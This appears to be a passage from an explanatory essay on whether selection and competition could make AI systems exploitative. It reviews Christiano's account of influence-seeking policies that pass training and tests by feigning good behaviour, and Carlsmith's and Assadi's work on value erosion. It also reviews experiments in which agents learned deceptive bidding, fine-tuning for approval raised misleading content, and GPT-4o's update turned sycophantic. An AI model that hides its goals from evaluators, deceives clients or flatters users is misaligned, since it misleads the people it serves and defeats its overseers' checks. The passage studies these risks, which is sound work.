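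Estep agrees with Boudry that current language models have no final goal in Omohundro's or Bostrom's sense. The models work on the constantly changing goals of millions of users at once. Even military users mostly rely on versions of the same general models. But Estep points out that developers already do for their models most of what a resource-seeking AI would do for itself.

| Goal that a planning AI might adopt | What developers do |
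|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Protect the model from attack, interference and termination |
| Keeping its final goal | Guard the model's parameters and instructions, a looser equivalent |
| Greater intelligence | Train more capable versions, increasingly with the model's help |
| Better technology | Make the model run more efficiently |
| More resources | Raise capital and buy computing power and energy |

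The developers do this to make money and keep up with rivals, whatever the model's dispositions are. An AI system can therefore gain resources through competition between firms even if it has no goals. Any resulting exploitation, such as a data centre that raises its neighbours' electricity bills, would be of a kind firms already commit.

Estep expects the arrangement to change gradually, as developers delegate more of these decisions. He compares this to a car with both a human driver and a self-driving system that learns from everything the driver does and takes over a little at a time, until the steering wheel no longer works. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's figures that its model Claude wrote a few per cent of the company's code before February 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. This shows how quickly a company can hand over work. It is weaker evidence that companies will also hand over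 decisions about money and shutdown, since people at Anthropic still direct and review the code.

Estep also doubts that natural selection has given AI systems goals of their own, because he sees little sign of new variation, large populations or generations that live and die. His doubt is less convincing for open-weight models, whose family trees on Hugging Face show a large population and inherited traits. Estep thinks models that reportedly resist shutdown are imitating human writing, which is roughly how Boudry explains apparent deception. If he is right, a model could behave as though it wanted to survive before any selection for survival had taken place, and later selection could then act on that behaviour.

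### How training could favour influence-seeking

Planning and selection can also work together. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this might happen during training. An algorithm tries out many policies, which are ways of turning a situation into an action, and keeps modifying those that score well. Suppose one of these policies seeks influence for its own sake and understands its situation. It will try to score well, because good scores lead to release and release brings influence. A policy that simply has the goal its developers intended will also score well, so the developers can't tell the two apart by their scores.

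An influence-seeking policy behaves well in training because doing so helps it gain influence, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect, and training keeps it because it behaves well. This can happen even if no previous generation of AIs gained anything by exploiting people.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would come across influence-seeking policies. It might do so often, because many different final goals could lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Even then, if its grasp of the intended goal were still imperfect when it became more sophisticated, a slight increase in influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal.

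Testing for good character can raise the share of AI systems that seek influence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate systems seek influence, and all 50 pass a test of honesty because they work out what the testers want. Of the other 950, 855 pass and the rest fail through clumsiness. The influence-seeking share then rises from 5% to 5.5%. If developers build each new batch from the systems that passed, ten rounds would raise the share to about 13%. A test lowers the share only if influence-seekers fail it more often than the others, and Christiano thinks such tests will be hard to design once the systems can outthink people.

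He expects influence-seeking systems to be useful and well behaved as long as good behaviour brings them influence. That would change if people came to depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover from many systems failing together. During a war or a serious cyber-attack, for example, systems that had behaved well for years might gain more by securing their position in the aftermath, so their past conduct would be poor evidence of what they would do.

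A commenter on Christiano's essay restates the point in terms closer to Hendrycks's, arguing that systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, and so become more common unless people weed them out. This version can apply after release as well as in training. Both versions require that some systems already seek influence, and Christiano gives reasons why training might produce such systems without showing that it has. His argument also applies more strongly to agents trained on long projects involving money and staff than to a chatbot that answers one question at a time, because the agents have more opportunity to gain by acquiring influence.

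### Two goals, one way of making money

Imagine that a company uses AI systems to run holiday flats. Half the systems have the final goal of curing a disease, and the other half have the final goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Both kinds need money to pursue their goals. Half of each kind advertise the full price, while the others leave out a cleaning fee and charge it on arrival. The company doesn't know the systems' goals and copies each system according to how much profit it makes. As in the earlier growth example, the exploitative systems increase by 10% a round and the others by 5%.

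| Final goal | Conduct | Share at the start | Share after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure a disease | Full price | 25% | 0.5% |
| Cure a disease | Hidden fee | 25% | 49.5% |
| Digits of pi | Full price | 25% | 0.5% |
| Digits of pi | Hidden fee | 25% | 49.5% |

Almost all the systems now charge hidden fees, but the mix of goals among them has not changed, because guests pay the same fee whatever goal the money serves. In terms of the Price equation, fitness covaries with conduct but not with goals.

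Goals affect the outcome when they change how systems behave during the competition. Suppose the medical systems spend part of their income on research as they earn it, which lowers their growth to 9% a round, while the pi systems save everything for later. Among the systems that hide fees, the medical share falls from 50% to 29% after 100 rounds and to about 1% after 500. If the medical systems also saved everything, they would keep their 50% share, and if the pi systems were the ones spending early, they would lose ground in the same way. Selection here favours saving, whatever the savings are for.

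A goal can also spread by accident. If 99 systems in 100 had the medical goal and the only pi system happened to discover the hidden fee, pi systems would make up half the population after about 99 rounds. The pi goal would not have helped them succeed. It would have spread because copying a system copies its goal along with its profitable conduct. If the company instead added the fee to its other systems' prompts, the conduct would spread without the goal.

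A third kind of system also has the goal of curing the disease but won't mislead anyone to achieve it. It advertises the full price and grows by 5%. Selection removes this kind almost as completely as deliberate targeting would. Competition can therefore eliminate a system's scruples without changing its final goal, and the scruples matter more to the people it deals with.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) discusses the idea that agents with good goals can keep up with their rivals by copying, or "stealing", their strategies. Christiano supposes that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. If people control 99% of the world's resources and such an AI controls 1%, we might then hope that people would end up with 99% of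 the influence. Christiano takes the reasoning from Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, then by symmetry each group should do as well as the AI, leaving the AI with 1% of the influence.

The symmetry fails if people are worse at competing. They could make up for this by having equally capable AI systems act for them, as someone who isn't strong enough to protect a child might hire a bodyguard. But Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that an AI system that defers to its users will also act on their mistakes, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano answered that users could ask for something broad, such as money and continued control over it, and leave the details to the system. He also conceded that people may hand resources to an AI with unwanted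 goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Strategy-stealing is much more reassuring about who ends up with the resources than about how they get them. If hiding fees is the most profitable strategy, agents with good goals can keep their share only by hiding fees too. Agents that refuse are relying on guests, courts or the company to make honesty profitable.

### Would competition wear values away?

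The holiday flats kept their mixture of goals because copying preserved the goals and neither one got in the way of business. Over longer periods, both of these conditions could change. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this might go wrong. In one, people who exist as software hand over more and more of their thinking to standard, efficient modules, until the economy is thriving but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, minds remain conscious but give up things like humour, dancing and art, because those who only work can afford to make more copies of themselves.

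In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition produces a world almost nobody would have chosen. If that world is drastically worse than what was possible, he calls it value erosion, a term coined by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. An evolutionary future need not be bad. It also need not involve exploitation, since Bostrom's tireless workers might treat one another fairly.

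Assadi's historical example is farming. A given area of land fed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone either took up farming or was displaced by farmers. Competition between human communities was enough to cause this, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers.

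Plenty of uncompetitive practices survive today. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and they could have more energy without the restrictions. Assadi thinks the freedom to keep such practices may be temporary. Most societies now live well above subsistence, so they can put other things before growth. Technology also changes so quickly that an advantage may disappear before selection has time to spread it. AI is changing quickly at present too, but its generations are so short that selection would also need less time.

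In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems. One is the problem on Scott Alexander's lake, where every fish farmer would prefer all the filters to stay on, so an enforceable agreement would leave everyone better off. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about cases like this, because better technology may make agreements easier to enforce.

He worries more about values that put an agent at a disadvantage even when nobody is wasting anything. His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most agents wouldn't burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, since they want to do something with the galaxies. Because a locust wants only growth, it has no such reason to hold back, and others can offer it nothing in exchange for slowing down.

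Other disadvantages are closer to ordinary business. An agent may refuse to lie or cause suffering. It may have frail humans to protect, or take time to consider whether its plan is right. It may spend money to ensure its successors share its values, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want. Selection can act on all these differences because they change what an agent does.

Carlsmith admits that he can choose the opponent from every imaginable value system, which makes it easy to find one that would win. Locusts may never arise, but he also sees a gradual pressure in their direction. An agent that treats money purely as a means must at some point stop accumulating it and spend it, while one that has come to value money for itself can keep accumulating. In the example of the flats, the systems that never spent anything would outgrow the medical and pi systems as soon as those began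 to act on their goals.

Which agent wins a competition depends on the environment, so the most ruthless one does not always come first. As Carlsmith puts it, a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. A member of his audience suggested that AI may work like markets, where competitors do well by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to people in proportion to their money, so they would protect human values only while people had enough of it.

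### What could stop the erosion

Exact copying is the most direct protection, because selection can't change goals that never vary. Assadi gives several reasons AI might preserve values better than people do. AI systems need not die and leave their work to successors who disagree with them, they can correct errors in stored information, and people could restore an earlier version if a system's goals drifted.

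Error correction could greatly reduce how often goals change as AI systems are copied. If each act of copying had a 1 in 1,000 chance of altering a goal, only 37% of lineages would still have the original after 1,000 generations. If each system stored three copies of its goal and followed the majority, and errors affected the copies independently, the chance of a change would fall to about 3 in a million per generation. After 1,000 generations, 99.7% of lineages would still have the original goal.

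Exact copying preserves only what is in the file. A system that keeps learning may come to pursue a different goal, and a developer that trains a new model from scratch isn't copying a goal at all. Exact copying also doesn't remove differences that already exist between systems. In the example, the pi systems could displace the medical ones without ever changing their goal. And because copying preserves bad goals as well as good ones, people would have to get the goal right before making it permanent.

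Agreements between competitors could also limit the pressure. Some writers expect AI systems to be very good at making agreements because they could show each other their code and prove that they will keep their word. Assadi is doubtful, because systems like today's neural networks may find their own workings as hard to read as we find our brains. People may also be misled by code they can read. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that would appear to check honestly whether a country had dismantled its nuclear weapons. The winning program looked sound to expert judges but could pass an object that contained very little nuclear material.

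If defence is much easier than attack, nobody needs an agreement. Assadi mentions the Andaman Islanders, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. For a long time, no farming society had ships that could reach them, so they could ignore the competition that transformed the mainland. A group with uncompetitive values might compete hard until it was safe, and then live as it wanted. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence will have the advantage in space, and so expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20%. Strong defences against conquest would do little to protect a tenant from a hidden fee, though, because AI systems can exploit their customers without conquering them.

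Assadi combines these possibilities with a world government, which could simply ban a practice that pays but that nobody wants. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three safeguards are missing, then its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who gives them 70%, 70% and 50% should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 24.5% or more. Three equal figures would each have to be under 37% to bring the result below 5%. Assadi uses the calculation to show how confident a person must be in at least one safeguard to dismiss the possibility, and he doesn't recommend particular numbers. The calculation leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, and its starting assumption is debatable. If agents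 with different values can compete equally well, as Christiano supposes in his argument, values could survive for a long time without any of the three safeguards.

A world government is one form of what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single actor that can control all the others. In 2004 he argued that, under certain conditions, only global control over what makes future minds successful could prevent the outcomes he feared. Such control is also dangerous. Assadi points out that a worldwide tyranny could stagnate and still last because it would have no outside rivals. Carlsmith finds the necessary degree of control frightening, but he still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of it, at least against locusts.

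The singleton could also be an AI system. Estep suggests that once it had no rivals left, it might see no reason to keep expanding and could protect itself with a small part of Earth's resources. He proposes that people consider merging the most powerful AI systems into one to end the competition between them. That would be safe only if the remaining system had wanted resources for security. A system that wanted to compute digits of pi would have behaved the same way while it had rivals, and it would still have a use for every computer on the planet after they were gone.

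## What happens when AI agents are put under selection in experiments?

Researchers can study competition between agents on a small scale by choosing an environment, running it many times and seeing which agents become common. Such experiments began long before language models existed.

### Tierra

In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer filled with short programs that could copy themselves. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their raw material. Mutations made the programs differ, copies inherited the differences, and programs that got more time and memory left more copies. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Tierra killed the oldest programs or those that made the most errors.

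The first program in Ray's experiment could only copy itself. Ray (1995) lists what followed as parasitism, immunity, hyper-parasitism, sociality and cheating. Ray told Messenger, the University of Delaware's magazine, that the programs "kept coming up with ways to exploit each other." Parasites had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter and quicker to copy. Hyper-parasites then took over the parasites' processor time. Some hyper-parasites came to work in groups, passing control of the processor from one to another, until a cheat appeared that kept control once it had it.

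Nobody gave these programs a task, so people were not selecting for any particular behaviour. But Ray did choose the conditions, which let programs run each other's code without penalty. Tierra shows that exploitation can arise even when nobody selects for it, if taking from neighbours carries little penalty. It is weaker evidence about danger to people, because the programs exploited only each other.

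Ray also wrote the first self-copying program himself. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random 32-byte programs and let them mutate and interact in pairs. Self-copying emerged alongside the ability to solve mathematical problems. So selection can begin without anyone designing a self-copying program, at least among programs this small.

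### Learning and selection

Researchers often use "evolution" for any change that competition produces in AI agents. In some experiments, they retrain a model, which changes its parameters. In others, an agent rewrites its own instructions, or each kind of agent stays the same but some kinds become more common.

Selection, in Lewontin's sense, requires a change in the make-up of a population, so one model learning to deceive is not evidence that selection favours deception. That model could still harm people, and a company might later copy it.

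### A market that selects prompts

The clearest case of selection among language-model agents is a market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, in which agents inherit their system prompts. All twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in each round they received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 unit per token. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement inherited a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Each market had ten runs of 25 rounds.

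These rules put the two populations under similar pressure at first.

| | Market with fines | Market with token charges |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to break even | 80% accuracy | 100 tokens |
| Average in round 1 | 37% accuracy | 309 tokens |
| Average income in round 1 | −215 | −209 |
| Average in round 25 | 94% accuracy | 160 tokens |
| Average income in round 25 | +70 | −60 |

A typical agent in either market would have gone bankrupt after about five rounds. By the end, the average agent was making money in the market with fines but still losing money in the token market. Agents in the token market were therefore still under pressure to use fewer tokens, and only 10% of their answers were correct.

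Rewriting prompts alone might change accuracy, because a language model may tend to make a prompt more thorough when it varies it. To check, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition without payments. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but a test with ten runs could easily miss a real effect.

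In the Price equation, the drift is part of the change during copying, while the payments act through the covariance. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041), so selection had some effect there. Rewriting might still explain up to about half of the rise from 37% to 94%. Its share is probably smaller, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, so there were fewer chances for rewriting. The token market is better evidence for selection, because accuracy fell there even though rewriting, if anything, tended to raise it.

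Selection also left the token market with little variety. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from the same founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

The agents could not have been scheming, because they had no way of learning what succeeded in the token market. The model that rewrote their prompts didn't know either, since its instructions were only to vary the text. Prompts that did well contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". An agent with such a prompt gave bad answers because it followed the prompt. An inspector who examined that agent on its own would find that it obeyed its instructions and had no plan to cheat anyone.

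### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because it is correlated with token use. Language models are better at long multiplication when they write out the steps, which uses tokens. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it.

When selection acts only on token use, a simple approximation for what happens to accuracy is:

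change in accuracy = (covariance of accuracy and token use ÷ variance of token use) × change in token use

The fraction is the slope of a line through a plot of accuracy against token use. It is positive here, so accuracy falls when token use falls. The approximation assumes that copies inherit the link between the two traits and that the slope stays constant as the population changes. A model that could use a calculator might give short, correct answers, and the same charges would then reduce accuracy much less.

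This result shows that the evolutionary argument's second premise, that exploiting others raises the number of copies a system leaves, is stronger than the argument needs. Wrong answers earned no more than right ones in the token market. They spread because they were associated with brevity, which was rewarded. A harmful trait can therefore become common without being an advantage itself, if it accompanies an advantageous trait and nobody penalises the harm. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest other possible links between harmful and rewarded traits. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and training it to win approval can make it flatter people at the expense of accuracy.

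The customers are the least realistic part of the experiment, because they kept paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. People who can check an answer would go elsewhere, although many buyers of legal or financial advice cannot check what they get. Pilgrim and colleagues also adjusted some settings after a pilot, and the agents never traded or communicated with each other.

A market could also charge for tokens and fine errors at the same time, a combination that Pilgrim and colleagues leave for later work. The final averages give a rough estimate of the fine needed to favor careful agents. A careful agent that uses 443 tokens per question and gets 6% wrong pays 283 units more per question in token charges than a terse one that uses 160 tokens and gets 90% wrong, but it avoids 84 fines per 100 questions. It therefore does better if the fine is above about 337 units, though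 both agents would need to earn more than 100 units per answer to stay in business.

### Training a model to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches from real product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between the two pitches. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments.

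They did the same with election messages and social media posts about news stories, and tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task. The instructions told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then judged how often the texts misled people or did other harm. These are the results for the version with comments:

| Share of texts with the behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
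|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the rises were small. El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14% is Llama's relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The 6.3% is in percentage points. Llama won about 56% of comparisons with its untrained version, where equally good pitches would have won 50%. In relative terms that is about 12% more wins, so misrepresentation grew only slightly faster than sales.

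The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. In one example, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78. Llama's posts became more popular while the number containing disinformation fell from about 80 to 57, so gaining popularity did not always require more disinformation.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation stayed the same on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

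Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to simulated customers. False claims may not have caused it, because the descriptions differed in other ways too. Neither the real nor the simulated customers received a product, so nobody could find out that a case wasn't silicone and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might notice fabrications and punish them.

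When the researchers tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. They report no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder knew its own true skills, costs and deadlines, but the client knew only what the bidders claimed. After bidding, agents reviewed what had happened and rewrote the strategy in their own instructions, while the models' parameters stayed fixed. The study tested six models and used GPT-4o both as the client and as the auditor that counted false claims.

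Deception was common before any agent revised its strategy. When the instructions did not mention deception, agents made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions, depending on the model. After the revision, they did so in 90–98% of sessions. Their share of contracts rose much more, from 2–10% to 20–48%.

More frequent lying probably doesn't explain most of this improvement. Averaged over the six models, false claims rose from about 3.3 to 3.7 per session, while the share of contracts won rose from 6% to 37%. The agents may have learned to lie more convincingly or to write better bids.

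When the researchers steered the agents' revision towards honesty, some agents still did very well, and Gemini won every contract. But the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi, a higher count than when they revised their strategies without guidance. The paper interprets this as more intense rhetoric, but it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so it is doubtful how honest these agents were.

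Deceptive strategies also worked better in new situations. After learning from one scenario, Gemini and Qwen agents steered towards deception won all the contracts in nine other scenarios, while Qwen agents steered towards honesty won 67%. This may be because a false claim of experience can work wherever the client cannot check it, while an honest bidder has to find real strengths that suit each job.

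The paper describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in evolutionary theory means one that a rare alternative cannot displace once almost everyone uses it. The experiment could not test this kind of stability, because agents revised their instructions only once and none left more copies than another. The winners also never had to do the work they had promised, so concern for their reputation could not restrain them.

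### Populations that copy success

In an early study of selection among language-model agents, cooperation spread in some populations. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of twelve agents play a donor game. In each round, one agent could give part of its money to another, who received double the amount. Partners never met again, so a giver could not expect its partner to repay it. The giver could see how generous its partner had recently been, and how generous that partner's recipient had been before that, going back up to three rounds. After each generation, the richest six agents survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

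Over ten generations, the outcome depended on the model:

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet:** cooperation grew in three of five runs.
- **Gemini 1.5 Flash:** results varied, and some runs improved before cooperation collapsed.
- **GPT-4o:** the agents' final resources declined in all five runs.

The successful populations of Claude agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their money in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which cooperation cannot get started, though five runs are too few to establish one. When agents could pay to punish others, Claude's agents did better on average, but Gemini's punished each other in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

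These models are now old, and it is unclear why they differed. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The trend may have come partly from how each model rewrote strategies, and the study had no neutral condition to separate this effect from selection. Unlike the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, these agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for it.

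Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied agents that write programs to play for them. Each program can read its opponent's code before the game. Using the model Kimi K2, they created agents that simply maximised their payoff, agents that did so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and agents that used deception when it helped. They had every type play every other and calculated how a population would change if successful types grew:

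rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

This is the replicator equation, in which a type becomes more common whenever it earns more than average. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied it to the measured payoffs rather than copying or removing agents over many generations.

In one game, players collected coins on a grid, earning a point for a coin of their own colour and losing two when an opponent took one of those. Agents that simply maximised their payoff took over, and the cooperative and deceptive agents died out. The other game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player nothing. The population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the initial mix of agents.

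Two much simpler strategies show how both outcomes can be stable. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The table gives each strategy's total after ten rounds.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

If x is the share of tit-for-tat players, they earn more on average when:

30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x)

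This holds when x is above 1/17, or about 6%. Tit-for-tat spreads above that share, and defection spreads below it. Players benefit from cooperating here because they meet repeatedly and can retaliate against defection. The agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study were more complicated, but many of their programs in this game also became variants of tit-for-tat. The study covers only two-player games and assumes that players can read each other's actual code, which firms would rarely allow.

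Exploitation is harder to answer in a large anonymous group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three recent models and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. The models had written strategies for both instructions in advance and turned them into code. After each generation, every user compared results with another user picked at random, and copied that user's choice with probability:

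1 ÷ (1 + e^−(the other user's payoff − own payoff))

Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, so a user would copy an equally successful person half the time and someone whose payoff was 0.1 higher about 52.5% of the time. This is weak selection, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of each of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

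| Game | Users choosing the group's interest, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users choosing the group's interest, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a shared benefit | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group size matters partly because it changes the payoffs. In the first game, each contribution of 1 is doubled and then split equally among the group. A contributor in a group of four gets back 0.5 and loses 0.5, while one in a group of 64 gets back about 0.03 and loses about 0.97. Small groups also make it easier for cooperative users to benefit from each other. If half the population is cooperative, one in sixteen groups of four will contain only cooperative users, but a group of 64 almost never will. Cooperation spread in the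 earlier two-firm example for the same reason, since one firm had most of the cooperators.

Selection also changed which developer's model people used. In large groups, users who told GPT-5.4 Mini to be selfish made up 65% of the population in the first game and 80% in the second. Selfish GPT agents did very badly in the first game when they played only with each other, while selfish Gemini agents cooperated enough to do quite well. But selfish Gemini users made up only 16% of the population in that game. A developer whose model softens the instruction to be selfish could therefore lose customers to one whose model follows it literally.

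The simulation could not show where selfishness comes from, because the researchers included selfish strategies from the start. The simulated users were anonymous, could not agree on rules and cared only about payoffs. Real users may stay with a familiar product or leave reviews that warn others.

### Which payoff rules favoured exploitation

| Experiment | What changed | What people or programs could do about exploitation | What happened |
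|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Population | Evolve defences | Parasites, defences and cheats appeared |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, fines | Population | Fine wrong answers | Accuracy rose |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, token charges | Population | Nothing | Useless answers spread |
| El and Zou | Model parameters | Choose the other text, without checking the facts | Harmful content usually rose |
| *Evolving Deception* | An agent's instructions | Choose another bidder, without checking its claims | Deception started high and rose slightly |
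| Vallinder and Hughes | Population | Give less to ungenerous partners | Cooperation grew reliably with only one model |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Population, by calculation | Read the opponent's code and retaliate | Cooperation could last in one game but not the other |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | Population | Cooperate less with the whole group | Selfishness won in large groups |

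Most of these results fit the earlier condition that exploitation is profitable when the gain exceeds the expected penalty plus the value of lost cooperation. The token market had no penalty, and its customers never left. In a group of 64, users could not single out a freeloader, so a selfish user did not lose the others' cooperation. Cooperation was stronger when agents could remember a partner's conduct and respond to it. For example, Claude's cooperation in the donor game weakened when Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record of past gifts. In Brennan and colleagues' model, good conduct likewise depended on how often people reward it.

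The outcomes depend on what a model already tends to do as well as on the payoff rule. Its tendencies affect which behaviour can spread and whether other agents punish that behaviour when they can. GPT-4o agents stopped cooperating even though they had the same information about their partners as Claude agents. Players in the coin game could retaliate, but the payoff-maximisers still won. Llama's disinformation fell even though its audience could not check the facts.

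The researchers chose the payoff rules, so these experiments do not show which rules are most common in real markets. They also do not show how fast selection would work there. Agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets began by losing about a fifth of their starting money on every question, a much harsher loss than most businesses face. The 2,000 generations of imitation would take more than five years if users reconsidered their choice daily and 167 years if they did so monthly, though the population may have settled well before the end.

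A round in the arithmetic markets was a single question. A company's agents could answer 25 questions in a minute, but selection would happen only when the company compared agents and replaced some of them. If the company did this once a quarter, 25 rounds of selection would take over six years.

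## Is such selection visible in AI systems already in use?

Researchers who run a simulated market can record which agents left copies. Companies rarely publish such records for the AI systems they sell, so evidence of selection in ordinary use has to come from announcements, incident reports and users' posts. For each case we need to know what varied, what people copied or kept, and whether exploitative behaviour was the reason. The reason is usually the hardest to establish, because a system that people keep using tends to appeal to them in several ways.

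### GPT-4o and its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

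The problem started in training, where OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included other changes, such as one to the model's memory of past chats. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

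A simple example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, training favours the flattering answer when:

6(1 − w) + 9w > 8(1 − w) + 5w

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one when w, the weight given to approval, is above one third. If three changes each add 12 percentage points to w, no single change crosses that threshold, but together they raise w to 36%, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

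OpenAI then had to choose between the new model and the one already in use. The new model did well in the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

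Sycophancy probably helped the model pass its user trial. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge them instead of giving better answers. But the trial users judged the whole update, which also included fresher data and changes to memory. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts compares versions that differed only in how much they flattered users, so we can't tell how much of the approval was due to flattery.

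It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was exploitative. Encouraging an angry person to quit a job can do far more harm than praising a bad poem. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which users usually give long before any harm from bad advice appears.

The quick withdrawal supports Boudry and Friederich's view that developers will remove AI systems that behave badly. OpenAI ran every copy on its own computers and could replace them all in about a day. It also promised to treat such problems as a reason to block future releases. However, it caught this one only after release, in a product with about 500 million weekly users, and users could easily see the fault. A model that flattered people more subtly might have stayed in use much longer.

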